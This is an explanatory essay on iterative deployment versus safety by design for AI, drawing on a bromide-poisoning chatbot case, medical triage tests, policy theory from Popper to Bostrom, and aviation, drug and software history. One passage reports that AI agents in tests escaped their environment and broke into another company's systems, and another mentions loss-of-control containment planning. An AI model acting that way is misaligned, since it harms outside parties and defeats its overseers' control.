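# Learning from deployment or designing safety in first: two strategies for governing AI

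## The two strategies and what each requires

Iterative deployment and safety by design are two strategies for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system in steps, watches what happens in use, fixes problems, and then releases the system more widely or in a new version. In safety by design, safety requirements shape the system from the start, and the developer must meet them before anyone uses it. The dispute is over how much a developer must know about a system before exposing people to it.

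A medical case shows the difference. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to cut chloride from his diet and had read in a reply from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that bromide can replace it, so he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. His doctors thought the reply probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal upper limit of 7.3. He hallucinated, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

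Suppose the developer of such a chatbot works by release and repair. The developer gives some users access, and one of them asks about salt, receives the answer about bromide, eats bromide, and falls ill. The developer learns of the problem only after this user has been harmed. The developer then works out why the chatbot gave that answer, changes the system, checks the change, and gives more people access.

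A developer who designs for safety identifies possible harms before building the system. For a chatbot, one such harm is that people will ask what they can eat or stop taking, and a wrong answer can poison them. Engineers then build the chatbot so that it cannot suggest eating any substance that isn't on a vetted list. Physicians test it on hundreds of such questions, and nobody outside gets access until it passes. This lets the developer address a danger such as bromide before any user is poisoned. But many people wait longer for a chatbot that would have helped them on most days, and the safeguards cover only the harms that somebody thought of.

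### How developers make and test a language model

Both strategies have to deal with how these systems are built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In pre-training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which is made of simple, connected calculating units. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's "weights", the strengths of the connections between units. This takes weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards replies that people prefer and penalises the rest, and alternates this with tests until the results are good enough. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that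 block harmful text.

Nobody writes a rule about bromide. Whatever the model has learned about bromide is stored in its weights, and researchers still understand the inner workings of such models poorly. An engineer can read every line of the program without learning how the model will answer a question about salt. The practical way to find out is to ask it in many wordings. Pre-deployment evaluation is largely an organised way of doing this, and it covers a small fraction of what users will later type.

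### The cycle of release and repair

The cycle begins with a limited release. The developer admits few users, or offers a weaker version, so that early failures stay small. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced that a feature for health questions would go first to a small group of early users, so that the company could learn and refine it.

The developer then observes the system in use by reading logs, complaints and news reports, while outsiders run their own tests. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the new feature 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 replies to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to an emergency department. Those 64 replies covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack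 and a diabetic crisis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The feature didn't make this mistake in any of 128 replies to four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

Diagnosis means reproducing the failure, varying the question and looking for a cause. One clue was that some of the asthma replies described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave reasons to discount it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few extreme cases, but only the developer could check this.

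To repair a deployed model, the developer can train it further, add a filter, or replace it with an earlier version (a rollback). In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) also list blunter measures, including blocking certain users, capping the number of requests, switching off a feature, forbidding a use, and shutting the model down. They recommend that the company decide before any incident which events trigger each measure and who has the authority to use it.

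Each repair has to be tested. In January 2026 Google removed AI-written summaries from searches about the normal range of liver tests, after the Guardian found that the summaries ignored age, sex and ethnicity. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still bring the summaries up. Hours later those searches had stopped producing them too, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Testers have to try wordings that nobody has complained about yet and check that the fix has not spoiled answers that used to be right.

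The developer then widens access. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI refined ChatGPT Health with feedback from waitlist testers and then opened it to the general public. New users bring questions that the early group never asked, so the developer starts observing again.

### Four conditions for learning from failure

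A developer learns from the cycle only if someone sees the failure, someone can trace it to a cause, the people affected survive it, and the fix arrives before something worse happens. The bromide case comes close to failing all four conditions.

Nobody recognized the harm for three months, though the man had noticed acne, tiredness and some unsteadiness. At first he told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements, and he explained about the bromide only as he improved. The exchange would have looked ordinary in the developer's records.

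A small release limits harm but makes rare failures even harder to detect. Suppose that one user in 100,000 gets a dangerous reply on any given day. With 1,000 users, the developer should expect one such reply every 100 days, and a month's trial has about a 74 percent chance of showing none. With 40 million users, it should expect 400 a day. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives 40 million as the number of daily users of ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch, though that number may well include everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

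Tracing failed because the doctors never obtained the chat log. They could only infer from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Without the log, a developer cannot tell whether the chatbot gave bad advice about food or sound advice about cleaning that the man misapplied, and the two problems need different fixes. Even a complete log might not settle the matter. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a study in which subtle changes in how people described their symptoms dramatically changed the advice, and the researchers do not know why.

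The man survived because doctors can often reverse bromide poisoning completely. If the reply had led him to something that kills within the hour, he would have died, but the developer could still have learned from the failure. It therefore matters whose survival the condition refers to. A user's death is irreversible harm, but the cycle continues for everyone else. A failure big enough to disable the people who would make the repairs stops the cycle altogether.

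As for whether the fault was repaired in time, the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 the question themselves while preparing their report. The reply again included bromide, with no specific health warning, so another person asking could have received the same answer. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the mistake, although their answers left things out. We cannot tell from one person's informal trial whether anyone repaired this particular fault or whether newer models are just better at chemistry and caution.

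### Three things that "safety up front" can mean

People who want safety settled before release may be asking for requirements, for a structure, or for a test. A developer can supply any one of these without the other two, and treating them as one demand causes much confusion.

Before building a system, the developer derives its requirements from a hazard analysis. This involves listing the possible harms, working out how each could come about, and deciding what must never happen. In *AI Safety*, the computer scientists Lu and Bengio (2026) have people define the system's goals, its boundaries, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. For the chatbot, one requirement might be that it tells anyone who describes trouble breathing to seek emergency care. Written requirements don't protect anyone by themselves, but engineers need them to know what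 to build, and testers need them to know what to check.

A structure goes further and makes a whole class of failures impossible, whatever text the model produces. With the vetted list of edible substances, a separate program is meant to check each reply and withhold any that suggests eating something not on the list. But if the original reply was about cleaning, the program would have let it through, because nothing in it was about food. Some built-in safeguards are not structures in this sense, because they may reduce the number of failures but don't rule any out. For example, ChatGPT Health came with a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues tried 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did.

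A test before release measures only how the finished system performs, regardless of how the developer achieved that performance. Someone has to choose the questions and the pass mark, and both choices are hard. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer chatbots on questions about breathing and lungs, and found that the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk replies from ChatGPT-5.5 and in 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Whether 4 in 50 is a pass depends on what the patient would have done without the chatbot, which the test cannot measure.

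Good test results can also mislead. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside its own benchmark, HealthBench, which includes emergency triage, yet the asthma failures still occurred. The University of Oxford reported that language models excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge but still pose risks to real people asking about their own symptoms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from the history of car safety, invokes the safety engineering principle that safety can be judged only in the context of use. On that view, testing a model without the people who use it cannot show whether it is safe.

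### Who gets access

"Deployment" covers several arrangements, and they differ in what a developer can still observe and undo.

In a public release, anyone can use the system through a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. A limited release works the same way for a chosen group. In both, the developer can keep logs, change the system quickly or switch it off.

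Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is later released to the public. The users are few and know the system, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders learn especially little about systems used this way. These systems can also have effects outside the company. Lu and Bengio describe tests in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that take many actions on their own to pursue a goal, got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

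Publishing a model's weights is different because anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. The developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what they do with it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions they propose would be largely unenforceable. A developer can approach publication in careful stages and publish a better version later, but copies already downloaded will keep giving the old answer about bromide.

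### Order and burden of proof

Hardly anyone holds either strategy in its pure form. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adopts iterative deployment as a principle and says that deployment aids safety. It also commits the company to evaluations before release and to layers of defence that would all have to fail together, and it expects to restrict riskier models to trusted users or secure settings. Lu and Bengio start with safety by design, then add monitoring and incident records for continuing improvement. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) insists that safety belongs in a robot's design from the beginning, but concedes that no training will cover every situation the robot meets. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) deals with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under its approach,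 evaluation also continues after release. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it is better engineering to design hazards out than to react to accidents, but they still plan for accidents because tests before release will miss some hazards.

The remaining dispute is over which step comes first, and who has to prove what before the next one. When ChatGPT Health launched, there was little independent evidence of how it handled a worsening asthma attack. OpenAI gave some users access through a waitlist to learn more. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such tools should at least demonstrate their safety in emergencies to outside examiners before widespread public use, and they suggest that rules like those for medical devices may be warranted. Their demand would still allow a waitlist, so the disagreement is about when to extend access to everyone. A developer who relies on release and repair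 extends access unless the trial reveals a reason not to, but a small trial often misses rare failures. Under safety by design, a trial that finds no problems is not enough, and the developer has to provide evidence that the system is safe before releasing it to the public.

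## Trial and error against anticipation before AI, 1945 to 2002

The debate over who must prove what before anyone takes the next step is older than AI. Philosophers and political scientists argued about it in relation to social reform, and later nuclear reactors and chemicals. People debating AI policy still borrow their arguments.

### Small steps, and steps that nobody can take back

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper compared two ways of reforming a society. A utopian reformer draws a blueprint for the whole society and rebuilds everything to match it. A piecemeal reformer picks one urgent evil, changes one institution, such as health insurance, and watches for what goes wrong. Popper preferred piecemeal reform because a mistake in one institution does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct, whereas a government that changes everything at once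 cannot tell which change caused which result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted politics to have the critical spirit of natural science. His advice was "to look out for our mistakes" (quoted in Cornelissen, *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, 2014).

The political scientist Charles Lindblom favored small steps for a more practical reason, that officials can't do the calculations a full plan needs. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official who has to set policy on inflation. To do it comprehensively, the official would list every value at stake, including full employment, business profits and small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls. Alternatively, the official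 could try to keep prices level, with one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies. Lindblom thought that the comprehensive method worked only for very simple problems, and that most officials make policy by limited comparisons, which they keep revising. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that this critique of comprehensive planning had held up well.

An official who works this way ignores most of what is at stake. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom answered that every important interest has a watchdog who will object when a policy harms it. That may be true of trade unions and banks, but it is much less true of people who don't know what is hurting them, like the man who ate bromide for three months.

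Popper and Lindblom also assumed that a reformer who notices a mistake can still undo it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted this about technology. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what he called the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, because the harm appears only after the technology has spread and people have arranged their lives around it. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against forty years of experience, mentions that countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up.

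Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse or correct later, and to keep the technology flexible, rather than try harder to predict. He listed competition, scale and long lead times among the things that make a mature technology rigid. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners may have ordered several more before they discover what is wrong with the first. His advice supports neither a regulator who wants every consequence worked out beforehand nor a company that puts a product in front of tens of millions of people and plans to find out afterwards what it does.

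The dilemma was real, but regulators could often escape it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes most of the successes to the tendency of new machines to cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can see the danger early. They have had more trouble with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with technologies that amount to a broad and loosely defined capability. A chatbot that will answer any question is a technology of this last kind.

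### Wildavsky's case against forbidding error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. Although the accident seemed a good reason to retract his recent article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", Wildavsky (1979) stood by it in *Trial Without Error*. He opposed the rule that nobody may try a new technology without a guarantee against harm.

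Wildavsky argued that people learn by making and correcting mistakes, so they have to discover what is safe, largely by using things. Scientists make progress by rejecting hypotheses, and voters correct a government by voting it out. Engineers rarely get a first model right, and they remove its faults as they gain experience with it. The second generation of a machine is safer because people put up with the first. A rule against acting until the outcome is known would stop people from doing anything new, and he wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. The rule would also preserve existing dangers, since fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from and more uncorrected faults.

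Wildavsky argued that tests couldn't supply the guarantee, because to prove that no harm will occur, a developer has to rule out one hypothetical after another, at enormous expense. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, made the same complaint more harshly. If a chemical looks harmless in a test at parts per billion, an investigator can always test at parts per trillion. If rats tolerate the heaviest dose that fits into their food, the investigator can force-feed them, or try mice or rabbits. The procedure includes no point at which to stop and call the substance safe, and Clark compared this to the Inquisition, whose torturers accepted no answer as proof of innocence. The objection is fair against an open-ended demand for proof of harmlessness, but it doesn't apply to a regulator who fixes a finite test and a pass mark in advance.

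Precaution also costs money, and Wildavsky (1980) argued in *Richer is Safer* that wealth itself protects people. He pointed out that from 1870 to 1970 nearly every increase in industry and wealth came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, accepted this as a long-run average but doubted that a bit more wealth makes an already rich country safer. Katzman pointed to Utah, which was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy.

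In a part of the letter that gets less attention, Wildavsky argued that heavy regulation leaves large organisations carrying the risk. If every firm has to guard against every conceivable risk, costs rise until small firms drop out, and the large organisations that remain respond slowly and all in the same way. He expected serious harm to become rarer under such regulation, but unforeseen events to be more likely to turn into catastrophes, because everyone would have made the same mistake and spent their reserves on prevention.

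### What he meant by resilience

In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book, Wildavsky defined anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. He defined resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to recover and learn from them. A ban on selling a certain drug is anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases is a form of resilience. Resilience therefore requires society to keep money, skills and variety in reserve. In energy policy, Wildavsky wanted many different sources so that no single failure could cripple the country, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

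*Searching for Safety* rests its case on three principles, which Short (1990) sets out and criticises in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. The principle of uncertainty is that nobody can ever be certain of the consequences. The axiom of connectedness is that the same acts and objects carry both safety and harm, so removing one risk usually adds another. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* gives everyday examples. If the sweetener cyclamate is banned, people eat more saccharin, and if needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive. The rule of sacrifice is that a system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. An economy, for example, adapts because individual firms go bankrupt.

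The rule of sacrifice works only when the parts fail separately. Short called this caveat critical, because in large, tightly coupled systems one failure sets off others. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who got which. People who may be harmed by someone else's error are unlikely to be comforted by a benefit to the average person. Short also doubted Wildavsky's historical argument that new things must do more good than harm, since society gets safer while new hazards keep arriving. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through public health monitoring that governments set up beforehand. Some of the gain in safety Wildavsky credited to trial and error therefore came from anticipation.

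The record of nuclear power, the subject of the letter, does not fully support either side. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island at zero, and those from the 2011 Fukushima accident at roughly zero, although the evacuation there killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed around 35 people soon afterward, and about 4,000 more will probably die early of cancer. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. Wildavsky was right to ask what people would burn if they gave up reactors. Yet the article credits much of nuclear power's record to layers of backup in equipment, procedures and training, which keep small failures from becoming large ones. Operators survived their errors and could learn from them partly because engineers had planned for errors.

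### Bostrom's objection

The discussion so far concerns disasters that leave somebody to learn from them. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002), a philosopher then at Yale, considered disasters that leave nobody. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for its victims, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. He used the term "existential risk" only for dangers that are both global and terminal, meaning that they would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

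He wrote that with such a risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before it has ever happened, rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. He added that human habits of dealing with risk come from wars, epidemics, poisonous foods and industrial accidents, and that not even the worst of these decided the long-term fate of the species. If that is correct, Wildavsky's century of rising safety is weak evidence about such risks, because humanity survived every disaster in it.

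One of Bostrom's scenarios is a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. People now make the no-second-try argument mostly about AI, but in 2002 he gave at least as much space to nuclear war and to tiny self-replicating machines as he gave to AI. His ways of preventing accidents with those machines are early examples of safety by design: engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. He was less sure that anyone would stick to such designs in an arms race.

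### How much of this Wildavsky had already granted

Wildavsky had granted much of this 24 years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a society in so precarious a position that the slightest error could spread and end in catastrophe, and wrote that it would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed to guard against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and to deal with whatever he had missed after it happened. Because he wrote "or", this wording implies that he should have been willing to guard against extinction even if it was unlikely, since nothing is more dangerous.

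In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky set stricter conditions for anticipation. He still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but Short reports that he preferred anticipation only when people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. If they have just one of the two, he leaned towards resilience, because prevention might do more harm than good. Wildavsky described the conditions as knowing what, when, how and how much, and then acting accordingly. A town on a river that floods every spring can meet them, because its residents know roughly when the water will come, how high it will rise and how to build a levee, and can then build one.

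A catastrophe that has never happened will usually fail these conditions, since people mostly learn to predict disasters from earlier ones. Wildavsky's default is then to rely on recovery, which is impossible by Bostrom's definition. Katzman repeated this default in his review without noticing the problem, recommending anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones. That advice is sensible for most inventions but useless for one that might kill everyone.

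The two men agree about large harms that people can foresee, but disagree about large harms whose likelihood nobody knows. Bostrom argues that when we can't tell whether something is dangerous, we still have to act on our best estimate, and that a risk exists for us as long as that estimate is above zero. He cites the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but it was a real risk given what people knew at the time.

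Wildavsky and Weiner also answered this, arguing that only a limited number of evils actually appear, out of a potentially limitless number that might, and that a society that prepares for all of them will exhaust itself. Bostrom's catalogue includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He leaves out supernovae and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to destroy humanity, but he bases this on his own judgement, not on frequencies. Wildavsky distrusted such judgements. He thought that people assessed risks badly, and that an assessor who then added "let's be conservative" was mostly defending a policy he had wanted all along.

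Experience can't settle the matter. Suppose that each trial of a technology has a one in 1,000 chance of ending everything. A society that runs 100 trials has a 90 percent chance of surviving them. With a perfectly safe technology, the chance would be 100 percent, so a clean record of 100 trials hardly distinguishes the two cases. If the society takes comfort from its record and runs 1,000 trials, its chance of surviving them all is about 37 percent. Economists have formal models of when it is worth waiting before an irreversible step, but those also require a probability as an input.

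The probability has to be estimated without waiting for the disaster. Wildavsky also recognized this, writing that anticipation depends on experience or theory and that "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Before testing the atomic bomb, physicists had a theory good enough to check whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Short thought that Wildavsky undervalued this kind of knowledge and that the search for safety should put more into basic science and less into trial and error.

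People can also learn about a catastrophe from smaller failures, without living through one. Nuclear operators learn about severe accidents from mild ones because the two often begin in the same way. Trial and error fails if the catastrophe develops differently from smaller failures, or happens before any of them. Much of the disagreement about existential risk is about which of these situations we are in, and we can't determine this from either Wildavsky's principles or Bostrom's definition.

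### The argument moves to AI

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, applies Wildavsky's side of the argument to AI policy. He asks what the law should assume about a new AI system before anyone knows much about it. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, governments hold an innovation back until its creators prove that it won't cause any theoretical harm. He quotes Wildavsky against this and would let people experiment by default, using lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection to deal with harm afterwards. He adds that rules written in advance, like a developer's list of hazards, miss what nobody foresaw.

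Thierer also makes an exception, allowing the strictest precautions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life and limb. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. Read literally, this exception is broader than Wildavsky's of 1988, since a harm would only need to be catastrophic. But Thierer also requires critics to prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis, not just hypothesise it. That requirement excludes an AI catastrophe of unknown likelihood, as Wildavsky's exception did.

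In late November 2024, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, used Wildavsky's ideas to criticize California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* argued that nobody yet knows the right safety measures and developers have to search for them by building AI, so the bill was wrong to assume that a government committee could choose them. The legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it before the essay was published.

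AEI also concluded from the rule of sacrifice that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy, because parts of the system must be free to face risks. The argument has some merit, since many independent groups working on a model will try things that its developer wouldn't, and Wildavsky liked variety. But his rule requires failures to stay within the part that fails, and nobody can recall published weights. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, which is a reason not to publish the weights of any model that might do great harm.

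Resilience has also found supporters who don't share Thierer's or AEI's politics. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) recommends resilience for the effects of AI on jobs, where forecasts are poor. Governments would prepare several policies and decide in advance which events trigger each one. Wildavsky's argument applies best to this kind of problem, because a labour market can recover from a bad year. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI governance concentrates heavily on prevention, with few proposals for managing a crisis.

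*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) goes further and recommends resilience against existential risk itself, which it considers more practical than slowing AI down or waiting for researchers to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Among other things, it proposes making sure that people could survive their own emergency measures for containing an AI system. On this view, Bostrom's division between endurable and terminal disasters looks less fixed, since preparation may make an otherwise terminal disaster endurable. But the preparations have to be in place before the disaster, so somebody has to take the danger seriously enough to pay for them while it is still hypothetical.

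## What aircraft, medicines, software and driverless cars showed

Makers of aircraft, medicines, software and driverless cars have all had to decide how much to prove about a product before people use it and how much to learn from its use. All four fields now do some of both, though they developed this mix in different ways. They learned from mistakes that usually harmed people other than those who made them.

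### Aircraft

An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority certifies the design. The worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer the manufacturer has to make it. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, American and European guidance sets the limit at about one per billion flight hours, and the design must not allow a single fault to cause it. Engineers can't confirm a rate that low by flying the aircraft, so they argue for it from the design. For example, if two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The real rate is higher if one exploding engine can cut the pipes of both, because the failures are then not independent.

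Much of this discipline came from studying crashes. The makers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, pressurised a test cabin many thousands of times, and it lasted so long that metal fatigue seemed no danger. But they had already used the same cabin for an overload test, and investigators later concluded that the overload had strengthened the metal where it would otherwise have cracked. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying its Comets, engineers made dozens of modifications to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The modifications had failed because nobody yet knew the cause of the first crash. Investigators found it only after the second crash, when they put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure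 until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

The aviation industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning TWA's. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share such warnings across the industry. Few people would report their own near misses without protection from punishment, so pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, generally waives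 penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

Certification and learning both failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing installed software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated an approaching stall. A false reading contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, before the new software was ready. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had seen the failure and traced its cause within weeks, so the only condition for learning it did not meet was finishing the repair in time.

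### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent. It tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell, and made 240 gallons. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all of the stock, and the few gallons they didn't recover caused the deaths. The FDA could act against the company only because it had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it didn't. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

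Thalidomide led to the next big change. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies before doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in 1961. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American licensee for more evidence. Requiring proof before sale protected most Americans, but it relied partly on patients elsewhere being exposed, since Kelsey became more suspicious after reading a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in people already taking the drug. A limited release is a weak safeguard if nobody has to track who receives the product. The American licensee had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, which the law hardly regulated.

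In 1962 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also made them wait for FDA approval. Under the 1938 law, an application had taken effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Today a company normally tests a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then up to several thousand. This is a form of staged release, except that the patients have agreed to take part and doctors monitor them for harm.

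Even so, trials before approval miss some harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Thalidomide caused such unusual injuries that doctors eventually asked what the victims had in common, but so many older people have heart attacks that a doctor treating one has no particular reason to ask about painkillers.

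Delaying new drugs also harms patients, but that harm is harder to detect. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients lost more than they gained. His critics answered that many of the missing drugs would have been useless and that the decline had begun before the law. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody files a report when a patient dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have treated.

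### Software security

Software developers had good advice about design early on. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for keeping intruders out. Under "least privilege", each program gets only the permissions it needs, so a hijacked program can do only limited damage. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so a forgotten rule locks out a legitimate user rather than admitting an intruder. "Complete mediation" means checking every request, and "economy of mechanism" means keeping the protective part small enough for people to inspect line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

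The usual practice was to hire a team to break into the system, patch the holes it found, and ship the product. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, criticized this approach in 1979. The defender has to close every hole because an intruder needs only one, and a team's failure to break in doesn't prove that none remain. A patch can also leave part of the hole open or break something else.

Whether patching eventually works depends on how many flaws a program starts with. If that number is limited, and people remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the remaining flaws should become harder to find and the rate of discovery should fall. Rescorla looked for this decline in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) and found no clear sign of it. The data were compatible with people finding flaws at the same rate for years.

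Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They searched the old source code to find when each of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 was introduced. Of these, 87, or 62 percent, were already in the first version they studied. The old code contained most of the flaws because it made up most of the system, not because it was especially bad. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed in seven and a half years.

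Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But it took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of them. A statistical model fitted to the reports suggested that people had found about 68 percent of the original flaws by the end, which would leave around 40 in the code. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline may have come from people losing interest. A longer follow-up makes that less likely. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues tracked OpenBSD over 22 years and still found that it became more secure with age, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

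Release and repair worked for OpenBSD, but slowly, with developers who cared more about security than most, and on code that mostly stayed the same. Until flaws were fixed, users bore the risk. That is normal for software, where licences usually disclaim liability and a published patch can show attackers how to break into machines that haven't installed it yet.

### When every repair misses the cause

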